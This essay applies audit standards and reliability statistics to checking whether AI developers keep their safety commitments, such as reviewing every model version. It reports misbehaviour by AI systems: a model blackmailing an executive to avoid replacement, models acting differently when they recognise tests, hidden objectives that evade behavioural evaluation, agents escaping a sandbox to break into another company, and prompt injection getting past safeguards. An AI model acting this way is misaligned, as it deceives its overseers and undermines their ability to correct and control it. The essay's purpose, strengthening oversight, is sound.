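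What an audit can catch also depends on which records the auditor starts from. IAASA gives the example of unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has invented some can check each recorded bill. That won't reveal bills the company left out, so an auditor who suspects omissions has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor who starts from the developer's 2,000 review files and looks for a matching release for each might catch a fabricated review, but can't catch an unreviewed version. To do that, the auditor has to start from the servers' records of which versions ran and look for a review of each.

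### Quantity and quality

Auditors judge evidence by its sufficiency, which is how much of it there is, and its appropriateness, which requires it to be relevant to the claim being checked and reliable enough to believe. Better evidence can partly make up for having less of it, but auditors need more when the risk of error is higher.

More evidence does not make up for poor quality. The PCAOB states that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate, and the international standard is only slightly less firm. Suppose the developer's software lets a reviewer tick "complete" before starting the review. Setting aside the statistical question of sample size, 2,000 ticked forms are then hardly better evidence than 20.

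An auditor gains more from a different kind of evidence that supports the same conclusion than from more of the same kind. If two kinds conflict, the auditor has to do extra work to find out why. Missing evidence can count too. IAASA gives the example of managers who refuse to put a requested statement in writing.

Both standards contain rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally better than evidence from inside it. Internal records are better if the company has effective controls over how staff create and change them. Evidence auditors gather themselves is better than what they hear about or infer, and originals are better than copies. Under the international standard, documents are also better evidence than speech, so notes written during a meeting are more reliable than someone's later spoken account of it.

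These rules have exceptions. An outsider who knows little about the subject is not a reliable source, and an expert hired by the company is not fully independent. IAASA distinguishes between a firm that publishes property prices for anyone to use and the same firm valuing a particular company's buildings at its request. In the second role, the firm counts as "management's expert", and the auditor has to examine its competence and objectivity. A testing firm that a developer pays to evaluate a model is in much the same position. Its report may be excellent, but being external is not enough to show how far it can be trusted.

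### The usual order, and an exception

Together, these rules suggest a rough order of strength, from weakest to strongest: answers from staff, documents the company made, what the auditor sees directly, records held by knowledgeable outsiders, and the results when the auditor repeats the procedure.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, gives a shorter list in a slightly different order, with observation below documents. From least to most evidence, the methods are asking, observing, inspecting documents and repeating the control.

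The reason is probably that an auditor usually wants to know how a control worked over many months. Observation covers only the time the auditor was there, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. At the Ports of Auckland, the trouble was on the night shift, so a visitor who watched the cranes at noon could have missed it. Documents can cover every shift, though staff can fill them in afterwards. An hour of watching may be more informative than forms about whether a control works at all, but the forms are usually better evidence of whether it worked all year.

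### Why asking is not enough

Suppose an auditor asks a developer's head of safety whether every version gets a review, and she says yes. She may be honest but mistaken if she is describing the written rule or only the releases she attended, or if nobody told her that an engineer skipped a review. She also has an interest in saying yes. Her colleagues may agree with her only because they learned the procedure from the same document.

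Under both standards, therefore, inquiry (the auditors' term for asking) is not enough on its own to show that a control works. It is much better at showing that a control doesn't work. An engineer who volunteers that the team skipped reviews for a week in March has given the auditor valuable evidence, because people seldom invent their own failures. The PCAOB notes more generally that auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

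It allows one exception. If an auditor has tested a control thoroughly up to October and must report on its state at the end of December, asking whether anything has changed may be enough to cover the remaining weeks, provided the risk is low. This exception would suit a frontier developer badly, because the fictional company would make more than 300 new release decisions in those two months.

AI developers have already relied on something close to inquiry. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive underlying evidence. Anthropic had security reasons for limiting access.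 Precise written answers are better evidence than a conversation with the head of safety, but these still came from the company under review.

Promises about the future are even harder to check, because there may be nothing to inspect. For claims about what managers intend, IAASA suggests checking whether they carried out earlier intentions, what reasons they give for their choice, and whether they can follow through. An auditor of OpenAI's compute pledge could have asked in 2023 whether anyone had reserved the chips and whose approval the safety team needed to use them. The answers might have shown early that the company was not set up to keep its promise, though they would not have proved that it would keep it.

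### Design and operation

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because people didn't carry it out properly. The PCAOB has auditors test design and operation separately. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. The control operates effectively if such people actually operate it that way.

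Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it still suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Gomez and colleagues recount that investigators found the company had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Someone who read only the policies would have formed much too favourable a view of the company's security.

An auditor often tests the design of a control with a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish with the documents and software that staff use. At the fictional developer, the auditor would follow one model version from the end of training to its first use and ask at each stage who could stop it. The auditor might find that the review produces a report that no one has to read before release, which is a design flaw that would remain even if every reviewer attended every review.

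The distinction also explains the two types of SOC 2 report, which technology companies commission from accountants to reassure customers about security and related matters. Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011) explains that a Type 1 report concerns a single date and a Type 2 report a period. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* adds that a Type 1 report does not assess whether controls work effectively in operation, and that a Type 2 report commonly covers 12 months. For example, ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the design and operation of a British technology company's security controls from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025.

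Suppose the fictional developer's release system blocks any version without a completed review. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could confirm that the block was suitably designed and in place that day. If engineers had switched it off for two weeks in March, about 80 versions could have gone into use without a review, and the report would not show this. A Type 2 report for the whole year might reveal the gap, depending on which records the auditor tested. It also lists the tests and their results, so readers can see any lapses the auditor found.

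The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, so a control that missed three reviews in 2,000 might still be judged effective. Those lapses matter more for the developer because they would make its claim that it never misses a review false.

SOC 2 also covers only security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and a company chooses one or more of these categories. A clean SOC 2 report is decent evidence that a company looks after its customers' data, but it isn't evidence about whether the company's model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise security certifications, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extends to whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

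### Two strengths of conclusion

Auditors also vary in how firmly they commit to their conclusions. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for most assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, allows two levels of assurance.

To give reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion. For the fictional developer, that opinion might read, "In our opinion, the developer completed a review before the first use of every version, in all material respects."

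For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer used any version without a completed review."

These differ in meaning, though a casual reader could easily miss it. An auditor who looked at very little could truthfully write the negative sentence, since very little would have come to the auditor's attention. The IAASB guards against this by requiring limited assurance to be meaningful, which it defines as raising readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". This low minimum leaves room for a wide range of effort, so anyone relying on a limited conclusion should read the description of the work before the conclusion.

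The phrase "in all material respects" also needs a careful definition. In financial audit, an error is material if it is big enough to influence the people who use the accounts. A few late entries out of 2,000 usually aren't material, but a single unreviewed model could be the dangerous one. A positive opinion might then conceal the event that the control exists to prevent, so the developer and its auditor would need to agree beforehand that a single missed review is material.

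A single report can give reasonable assurance on some matters and limited assurance on others. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that does this for a company's sustainability disclosures. An AI auditor could similarly give reasonable assurance that reviews took place on time, which can mostly be checked from records, but only limited assurance that they were thorough.

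### Tests for a frontier developer

Gomez and colleagues have translated much of this into a table of the evidence that an auditor would need for reasonable assurance about a frontier developer. It lists 13 kinds of evidence across five phases of a model's life, each with an example of a test. One from each phase gives a fair idea of the whole:

| Phase | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Governance charter and safety framework | Find documented cases in which the framework halted or materially changed a decision |
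| Data governance | Records of where training data came from | Trace worrying outputs back to their source and check the filters |
| Model development | Saved copies of the model's weights | Verify that the version tested for safety is the version deployed |
| Before deployment | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Confirm that evaluators tried hard to draw out the model's abilities and that the results are accurate |
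| After deployment | Incident reports | Verify that incidents led to changes in the model, the controls or the policy |

A release delayed for safety reasons is stronger evidence than a policy document because delay is expensive. A company that held back a profitable model for a month because of its safety framework has shown that it will give up revenue to follow that framework. If an auditor finds no such case, the result is ambiguous, since the company may have had no dangerous models or may have ignored its framework. Staff could also relabel an ordinary delay as a safety decision, so an auditor should look for messages written before the decision and check that someone wanted to release the model and was overruled.

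Another test is to check unredacted board and risk committee minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Overruling an objection can still be careful if the directors had a good answer to it, but they should have recorded that answer. Directors who expect an auditor to read the minutes may prefer not to record dissent, so the auditor would do well to ask the people who raised concerns whether the minutes reflect what they said.

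An auditor can check whether the deployed model is the one reviewers tested by comparing fingerprints of the two models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the file containing the weights. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so a match is nearly conclusive evidence that the weights are the same. The fingerprint doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which can also affect what it does. A developer may also change the fingerprint for a legitimate reason, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The auditor would then need evidence that the compressed version behaves like the tested one.

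Checking dangerous-capability evaluations takes the most expertise. An auditor who repeated some of Anthropic's early evaluations with better techniques might have found the weak questioning of models that the company admitted in 2024.

Gomez and colleagues present the table as an illustration and do not report trying it on a real developer. Several of the tests depend on material that companies guard closely, such as unreleased weights and raw logs of attempts to break the safeguards. An auditor without that access could still do some of the governance tests, but would have much weaker grounds for a positive opinion.

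### Evidence for the claimed review

The fictional developer could offer the following evidence that it reviews every version before use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The head of safety says that every version gets a review. This misses any exception she doesn't know about or would rather not mention.

2. The company has a signed form for each review. The forms miss any version that has no form, and staff may have completed some of them after release. A signature also reveals little about the work behind it. According to CAQ (2019), the Center for Audit Quality in the United States, verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control was effective. The auditor should look at how the reviewer identified and investigated unexpected results and what the reviewer concluded. For a capability review, that might mean finding out what the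 reviewer did when a score jumped.

3. The auditor watches a review from beginning to end. This shows that the reviewers know how to do one. It misses all the reviews that the auditor did not watch, including those that staff did in a hurry.

4. The auditor takes the servers' log of every version that ran and matches each first use to the time its review ended. This can expose missing and late reviews throughout the year. It misses versions that someone ran on a machine outside the log, and the auditor must first check that engineers can't edit the log. It also reveals nothing about the depth of the reviews.

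5. The company that rents computing capacity to the developer supplies its own record of when jobs ran. The developer can't easily alter this record, which makes it a useful check on the server log. It misses anything on the developer's own hardware, and the supplier probably can't tell which model version a job involved.

6. The auditor repeats the review on a selection of versions, after matching their fingerprints to the versions in use, and compares the results with the reviewers' findings. This is the only item on the list that directly tests whether the reviews could find a danger. It misses problems in versions that the auditor did not select. If the auditor reuses the developer's questions, it also misses anything that those questions can't detect.

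The sixth item is the strongest evidence about quality, but it can't replace the fourth. An auditor could repeat 20 reviews, find all of them excellent, and never learn that 30 other versions had no review. With a small budget, the best combination is probably the server log for the whole year and a few repeated reviews. Interviews are still useful, mainly because someone may explain where the log is incomplete.

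### Auditing without agreed rules

A sceptic could object that this reasoning relies on the authority of financial auditing, but AI safety lacks agreed rules like those auditors use to check a company's accounts. The IAASB defines assurance as a conclusion about a subject measured against criteria, so no such conclusion is possible without criteria.

AI developers have less to measure against. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and often have no stable right answer to evaluate it against. They may have to settle for showing that a model is no worse than an existing system. Two teams may also mean quite different things by "robustness". An auditor could confirm that a model scored 40% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but there is no agreed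 rule for whether 40% is safe.

An auditor can check whether a control exists and operates before anyone agrees on whether it is enough. AUASB's *ASAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2015), an Australian standard, covers this kind of work. The auditor starts from a stated control objective, judges whether the control's design is suitable for achieving it and, if the engagement includes it, tests whether the company put the control in place and operated it as designed. For example, the objective could be that no version goes into use before its review is complete, which an auditor can test with logs and timestamps.

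Accounting is also less settled than the objection implies. The value of an investment that nobody trades depends on a specialist's judgement, and the PCAOB has auditors examine the specialist's data, methods and main assumptions. An auditor could examine a capability evaluation in the same way, asking whether the questions were hard enough and whether the model had the tools a real attacker would give it. The comparison is limited, because a bad valuation is usually discovered when someone sells the investment, while a mistaken judgement that a model is harmless might go unnoticed for years or be discovered only in a disaster.

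The reply succeeds for every assertion in the developer's claim except the last, that the reviews could have found a danger. That is still partly a matter of expert opinion. An honest report would state the control objective next to the conclusion, because a reader who sees only "reasonable assurance" may assume it applies to the model's safety.

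## How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose the fictional developer's auditor picks 59 of the year's 2,000 decisions to put a version to use, compares each with the server log, and finds a completed review every time. This sample doesn't prove that the developer never skips a review. It supports a much weaker conclusion, and a short calculation is enough to work out how much weaker.

### The zero-failure bound

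Let p be the true lapse rate, the share of decisions that had no completed review. An auditor who picks one decision at random has a 1 − p chance of finding a review. If the auditor makes n independent checks, the chance of finding a review every time is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the developer skipped 5% of its reviews, the chance that 59 checks would find no lapses is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, statisticians would say that a clean sample supports a lapse rate under 5% at 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is under 5% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe about the developer beforehand.

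For any other lapse rate p, we can find the number of checks by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and when p is small the denominator is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. A clean run of n checks therefore rules out lapse rates above roughly 3/n.

| Lapse rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Unreviewed versions this rate would mean, out of 2,000 |
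|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200 |
| 5% | 59 | 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 |

A clean sample of 59 is therefore compatible with about 100 unreviewed versions. If the developer had skipped 20 reviews, the auditor would still have a 55% chance of drawing a clean sample.

The last row requires more checks than there are decisions because the formula assumes an unlimited number of decisions. An auditor who never picks the same decision twice needs somewhat fewer checks. At 95% confidence, it takes 1,553 clean checks to rule out two or more missing reviews among the 2,000, and 1,900 to rule out even one. An auditor who has checked 1,900 may as well check the other 100, so a developer that claims never to skip a review should check every decision, preferably with software.

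Sampling is much better at disproving the claim, since one unreviewed version among the 59 would be enough. The calculation applies only if the auditor chooses the sample at random and staff don't know in advance which week the auditor will examine.

### Rare disasters

A company can check all its reviews, but it can only wait to see whether catastrophes happen.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take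 about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost the smaller distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But those miles include a fatal crash in September 2025, described in Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes that weren't the driver's fault. With exactly one death, the distance required rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic, Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately.

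Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, they also estimated that if testers found and fixed bugs until the software reached that failure rate, the last bug they had to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

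Testing can sometimes go much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. AI developers can also speed up testing by running many test conversations at once. But Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) points out that when testing is this fast, the main doubt shifts to the test set-up and to whatever judges the answers. If an automatic grader fails to recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, even a million clean results are no evidence that the system doesn't give such answers.

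Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence still, because developers have operated for so few years. Suppose a developer has operated for four years without causing a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, this rules out only annual probabilities above 53%. Ruling out those above 1% would take 299 clean years.

Four years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a developer is careful. If a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5% chance, the careful one has a 99.6% chance of causing none in four years and the careless one has an 81% chance. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should be about 55% confident that it is careful after those four years.

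Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a rule for an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing. The observer should give it even odds of running for the same time again without failing. Four years without a failure would justify even odds of another four. Anyone who knows something about how the system works can be more confident than this, but the extra confidence has to come from that knowledge and not from the four years.

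### What changes when the system is an AI model

All this arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same, that the tests resemble real use, and that the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Aircraft software roughly meets these conditions between updates, but AI models often don't.

Developers often replace or retrain their models, so a long clean record usually belongs to a model that is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even a small repair to ordinary software required another long run of the program before anyone could be highly confident that the repair had introduced no new fault.

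A company might reply that its previous models were all safe. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, there would be about an 8% chance that the next one isn't safe. Littlewood and Strigini thought this estimate was probably optimistic, because new projects are less like old ones than the formula assumes. It may be very optimistic for AI, since developers build each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

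Tests also have to sample the situations that occur in use. This is difficult with ordinary customers and harder with attackers, who look for inputs that cause failures. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts may look good in a test, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get through about half the time. Bengio and colleagues reported roughly that success rate for prompt injection.

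Testers of aircraft software could reasonably assume that it behaved the same in tests as in real use. But a language model may recognise a test from its wording or artificial setting, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

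Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. The researchers did not control which belief the model expressed, so something else about those runs might explain part of the gap. A gap that large is still a good reason to distrust a clean result from a test the model could recognise.

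Clean test results are weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Normally, 10,000 clean tests would support a failure rate below 0.03%. If the model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 would count, and the upper bound would rise to 0.3%. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised and so can't calculate a reliable bound.

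### Can behavioural tests show that something is absent?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly observe what models say and do, but a model that hides an objective throughout its tests produces the same results as a model without one. The results therefore can't put an upper limit on the chance that a hidden objective exists.

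Their objection is fairly narrow. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within a stated limit, but they object to using the same tests to show that a model is not deceptive.

The logic is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. But if a model revealed its objective in 1% of tests, and the testers recognised it each time, the model would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests undetected. A clean result is therefore good evidence against hidden objectives that appear occasionally, but no evidence against those that never do. "Cannot verify" is right about the latter, which become more worrying as models get better at recognising tests.

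The claim about what governance requires is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and other governance documents. For each, they compared the model access that the evidence seemed to require with the access outside evaluators usually get. They concluded that the two did not fully match across all the claims in any document, but they checked only four documents against the original text. They also inferred much of what the documents require. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful description would have to show that hidden objectives are absent, which the Act does not directly require. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have deliberately required a good process because proof was unattainable.

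Seth and Sankarapu recommend that evaluators also look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators could also alter parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones cause a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training.

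These results are impressive, but the probe would be harder to use in practice, where deception may be rare. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Researchers also have to validate a probe on deception they already know how to produce, so they can't be sure it would detect an unfamiliar kind.

Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that they might be replacing one fragile form of assurance with another. They propose a voluntary trial in which an independent verifier repeats all three kinds of internal test, using thresholds fixed in advance, and publishes the results even if the tests fail. Parts of the trial are not yet practical for the largest models, but it still seems worth running because agreement between three methods would be harder to fake than a good score on one. If the trial fails,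 Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

### Counting near misses

One way to learn about rare disasters is to count the more common events that lead to them. Bishop (2016), replying to Kalra and Paddock in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that distance in a year.

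Later results support the idea. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American insurers' research institute IIHS, found from only about 50 million driverless miles that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Estimating deaths from crashes, however, requires assuming that a similar proportion of crashes are fatal for both kinds of driver. Waymo reports that through March 2026 its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The mix of crashes therefore differs from that of human drivers, and the proportion that are fatal may differ too. Waymo also reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, so the different mix is unlikely to have cancelled the benefit.

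The fictional developer could count how often its release system blocked an unreviewed version. Forty blocked attempts in a year would be more informative than a year without a disaster. But the count would reveal much about catastrophes only if staff recorded nearly all the attempts and serious failures developed in the same way as minor ones. That similarity is plausible when the cause is carelessness, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, since there might be no minor failures to count.

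### Multiplying barriers

A developer could also argue that a disaster would require several safeguards to fail. Suppose a dangerous request must get past the model's own training, then a filter, then a monitor, and each fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three will fail once in a million times. About 300 clean tests of each safeguard would roughly support this figure, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about three million clean tests.

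The argument depends almost entirely on failures being independent, and experience with ordinary software is discouraging. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

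AI safeguards may share more weaknesses than those programs did, particularly if a developer builds its filter and monitor from similar models. If one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three safeguards for the same reason, the true failure rate is at least 1,000 times the calculated one. Testing directly for shared failures brings back the original problem, because they can be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs would probably run for 100 years without failing together, even though the true rate of joint failure was about 1,000 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

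Barriers are still valuable, partly because they can limit the harm from a model whose objectives nobody has been able to verify. Seth and Sankarapu accept this, but note that the protection lasts only as long as the barriers hold. A developer relying on them should test them together, against attackers who know about all three.

### Starting from prior confidence

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior belief they can defend, assumes the worst about everything else, and then updates on the clean record.

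Suppose an engineer has examined the software that blocks unreviewed versions and is 90% confident that it contains no fault that could ever let one through. Call this confidence θ. If the software does have a fault, let p be its chance of failing each time. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is at most

((1 − θ)/θ) × p(1 − p)ⁿ

with p set to its worst possible value. That value is 1/(n + 1), because a much larger p would probably have caused a failure already and a much smaller one would seldom cause a failure at all. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance of failure next time is at most about 1 in 24,000. With a starting confidence of 50%, it is about 1 in 2,700. An observer with no prior knowledge, using Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds rule, would put it at about 1 in 1,000.

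The improvement comes largely from the 90%, so the engineer needs good evidence for that figure, independent of the 1,000 uses. The block must also stay unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini think sound engineering can support a belief that software has no faults, but they complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proven" properties turned out to be false. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes expensive analyses of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong" and does not attribute the errors to dishonesty.

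Ninety per cent might be reasonable for a short program that checks whether a review exists, but it would be very hard to defend for a large language model, because attackers regularly find new ways around its safeguards.

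## What would continuous, quantitative evidence consist of?

An engineer may be 90% confident today in the software that blocks unreviewed versions, but a colleague may change that software next week. Anyone who relies on the 90% figure needs new evidence whenever something relevant changes. The practical way to get it is to keep measuring a few quantities, tie each one to a claim that people rely on, and decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result.

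### From a claim to an indicator

The fictional developer could turn its claim about reviews into an indicator in six steps.

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be false. "We review our models carefully" is compatible with almost anything. "No version goes into use, inside or outside the company, before its dangerous-capability review is complete" is not.

2. Name the event that would show the claim to be false. One version that ran before its review ended would be enough. The company also has to settle what counts, for example whether a compressed copy of a reviewed model is a new version, and whether a ten-minute trial by one engineer is a use. If it settles this after a breach, whoever decides will already know which answer is convenient.

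3. Choose a quantity that would reveal the event. The number of hours that reviewers worked would not. The share of versions with a completed review before their first use would.

4. Define the numerator and the denominator, and the source of each. The numerator is the number of first uses that followed a completed review. The denominator is every first use in the servers' log, which the release team does not keep. A first use that nobody can match to a review counts as unreviewed.

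5. Set the threshold and the response in advance. The threshold here is 100%. If the figure falls below it, engineers withdraw the version within an hour, reviewers examine it, and someone outside the release team finds out what it did in the meantime.

6. Record every breach and its cause, including breaches that turned out to be harmless.

It is easy to choose the wrong denominator when calculating review coverage. Suppose the release team's register lists 1,960 versions, all with completed reviews, but the servers' log shows that 2,000 versions ran. Coverage is 100% if the developer divides by the number in the register and 98% if it divides by the number in the log. The number in the log is the right denominator for testing whether every version that ran was reviewed.

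If a developer fixes its response in advance, staff don't have to argue during an incident that an expensive training run should stop. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is the right default when staff are in doubt. But the post doesn't give the number of alarms, pauses or times staff let a run continue, so outsiders can judge only the rule's design.

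OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system "surfaces" the activity. The 30 minutes start only when the system detects something, so an action it never detects can't count as late. Testers who stage breaches know when each one began and could measure the delay from then.

### Four indicators for the fictional developer

Coverage alone isn't enough, since a review may be late or worthless, or the company may ignore it. The developer could track four quantities:

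| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Threshold | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | First uses that followed a completed review | All first uses in the servers' log | 100% | Withdraw the version, review it and examine what it did |
| Late reviews | Reviews that ended after first use | All first uses in the servers' log | 0 | Find out who released the version and why the block failed |
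| Overrides | Versions put to use against the reviewers' objection | All versions that reviewers objected to | 0 | Send the written reasons to the board within 24 hours |
| Planted faults caught | Planted faults that reviewers reported | All planted faults | 90% of the last 50 | Repeat recent reviews of the same type |

Late reviews should be counted separately from missing ones because they have different causes. Suppose 40 versions went into use without a completed review, and 35 were reviewed a few hours later but five never were. The 35 late reviews may mean that the queue is too long, and the five missing ones that somebody has found a way around it. A reviewer who knows that customers already have a version may also be reluctant to find anything wrong with it.

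The override rate also depends mostly on the denominator. If managers release 2,000 versions, including all ten that reviewers objected to, the company has overridden its reviewers in 0.5% of releases, or in 100% of the cases where they objected. Only the second figure shows that the reviewers have no power.

Planted faults test whether the reviews work. Airports have long tested their screeners this way, by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports were presumably screening every passenger. For AI reviews, a small team could secretly train some versions to have a dangerous skill, or a harmless one that is equally hard to find, and add them to the reviewers' queue. The team would keep a sealed list of the planted versions so that none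 reached users.

Suppose reviewers catch 46 of 50 planted faults in a year, or 92%. A 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 81% to 98%, so reporting "92.0%" would suggest too much precision. Monthly figures would be nearly useless. With four planted faults a month, reviewers who catch 90% of faults would catch all four in about two months out of three, and reviewers who catch only 70% would do so in about one month out of four. The developer should publish the counts along with the percentage.

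The catch rate also helps estimate how many real dangers the reviewers missed. Harlan Mills, a programmer at IBM, proposed in the 1970s that testers seed software with known errors for this purpose. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted faults and find r real dangers, they have probably missed about r(1 − c)/c more. For example, if they find ten real dangers and catch 92% of the planted faults, they have probably missed about one real danger. If they catch only 50%, they have probably missed about ten. The estimate assumes that real dangers are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because the team can only plant dangers it has already thought of.

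### When 98% coverage misleads

If the developer failed to review 40 of its 2,000 versions, those 40 would probably carry more than 2% of the danger, because they are unlikely to be a random sample. The most capable versions most need review, but they also take the longest to review, and engineers and customers are most impatient to use them, so the pressure to skip their reviews is greatest.

Suppose 40 versions are major new models, each with a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the other 1,960 are small updates, each with a 0.01% chance. The expected number of dangerous versions is 40 × 0.05 = 2 among the major models and 1,960 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.2 among the updates. A developer that reviews every update and no major models covers 98% of versions but only about 9% of the expected number of dangerous ones.

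The developer could report coverage separately for major models and small updates, which in this example would be 0 of 40 and 1,960 of 1,960. This is simpler than weighting each version by its estimated danger and publishing a single percentage, which would hide the fact that the weights are guesses. The developer still needs a rule for which versions are major, and should set it before anyone knows which reviews will be late.

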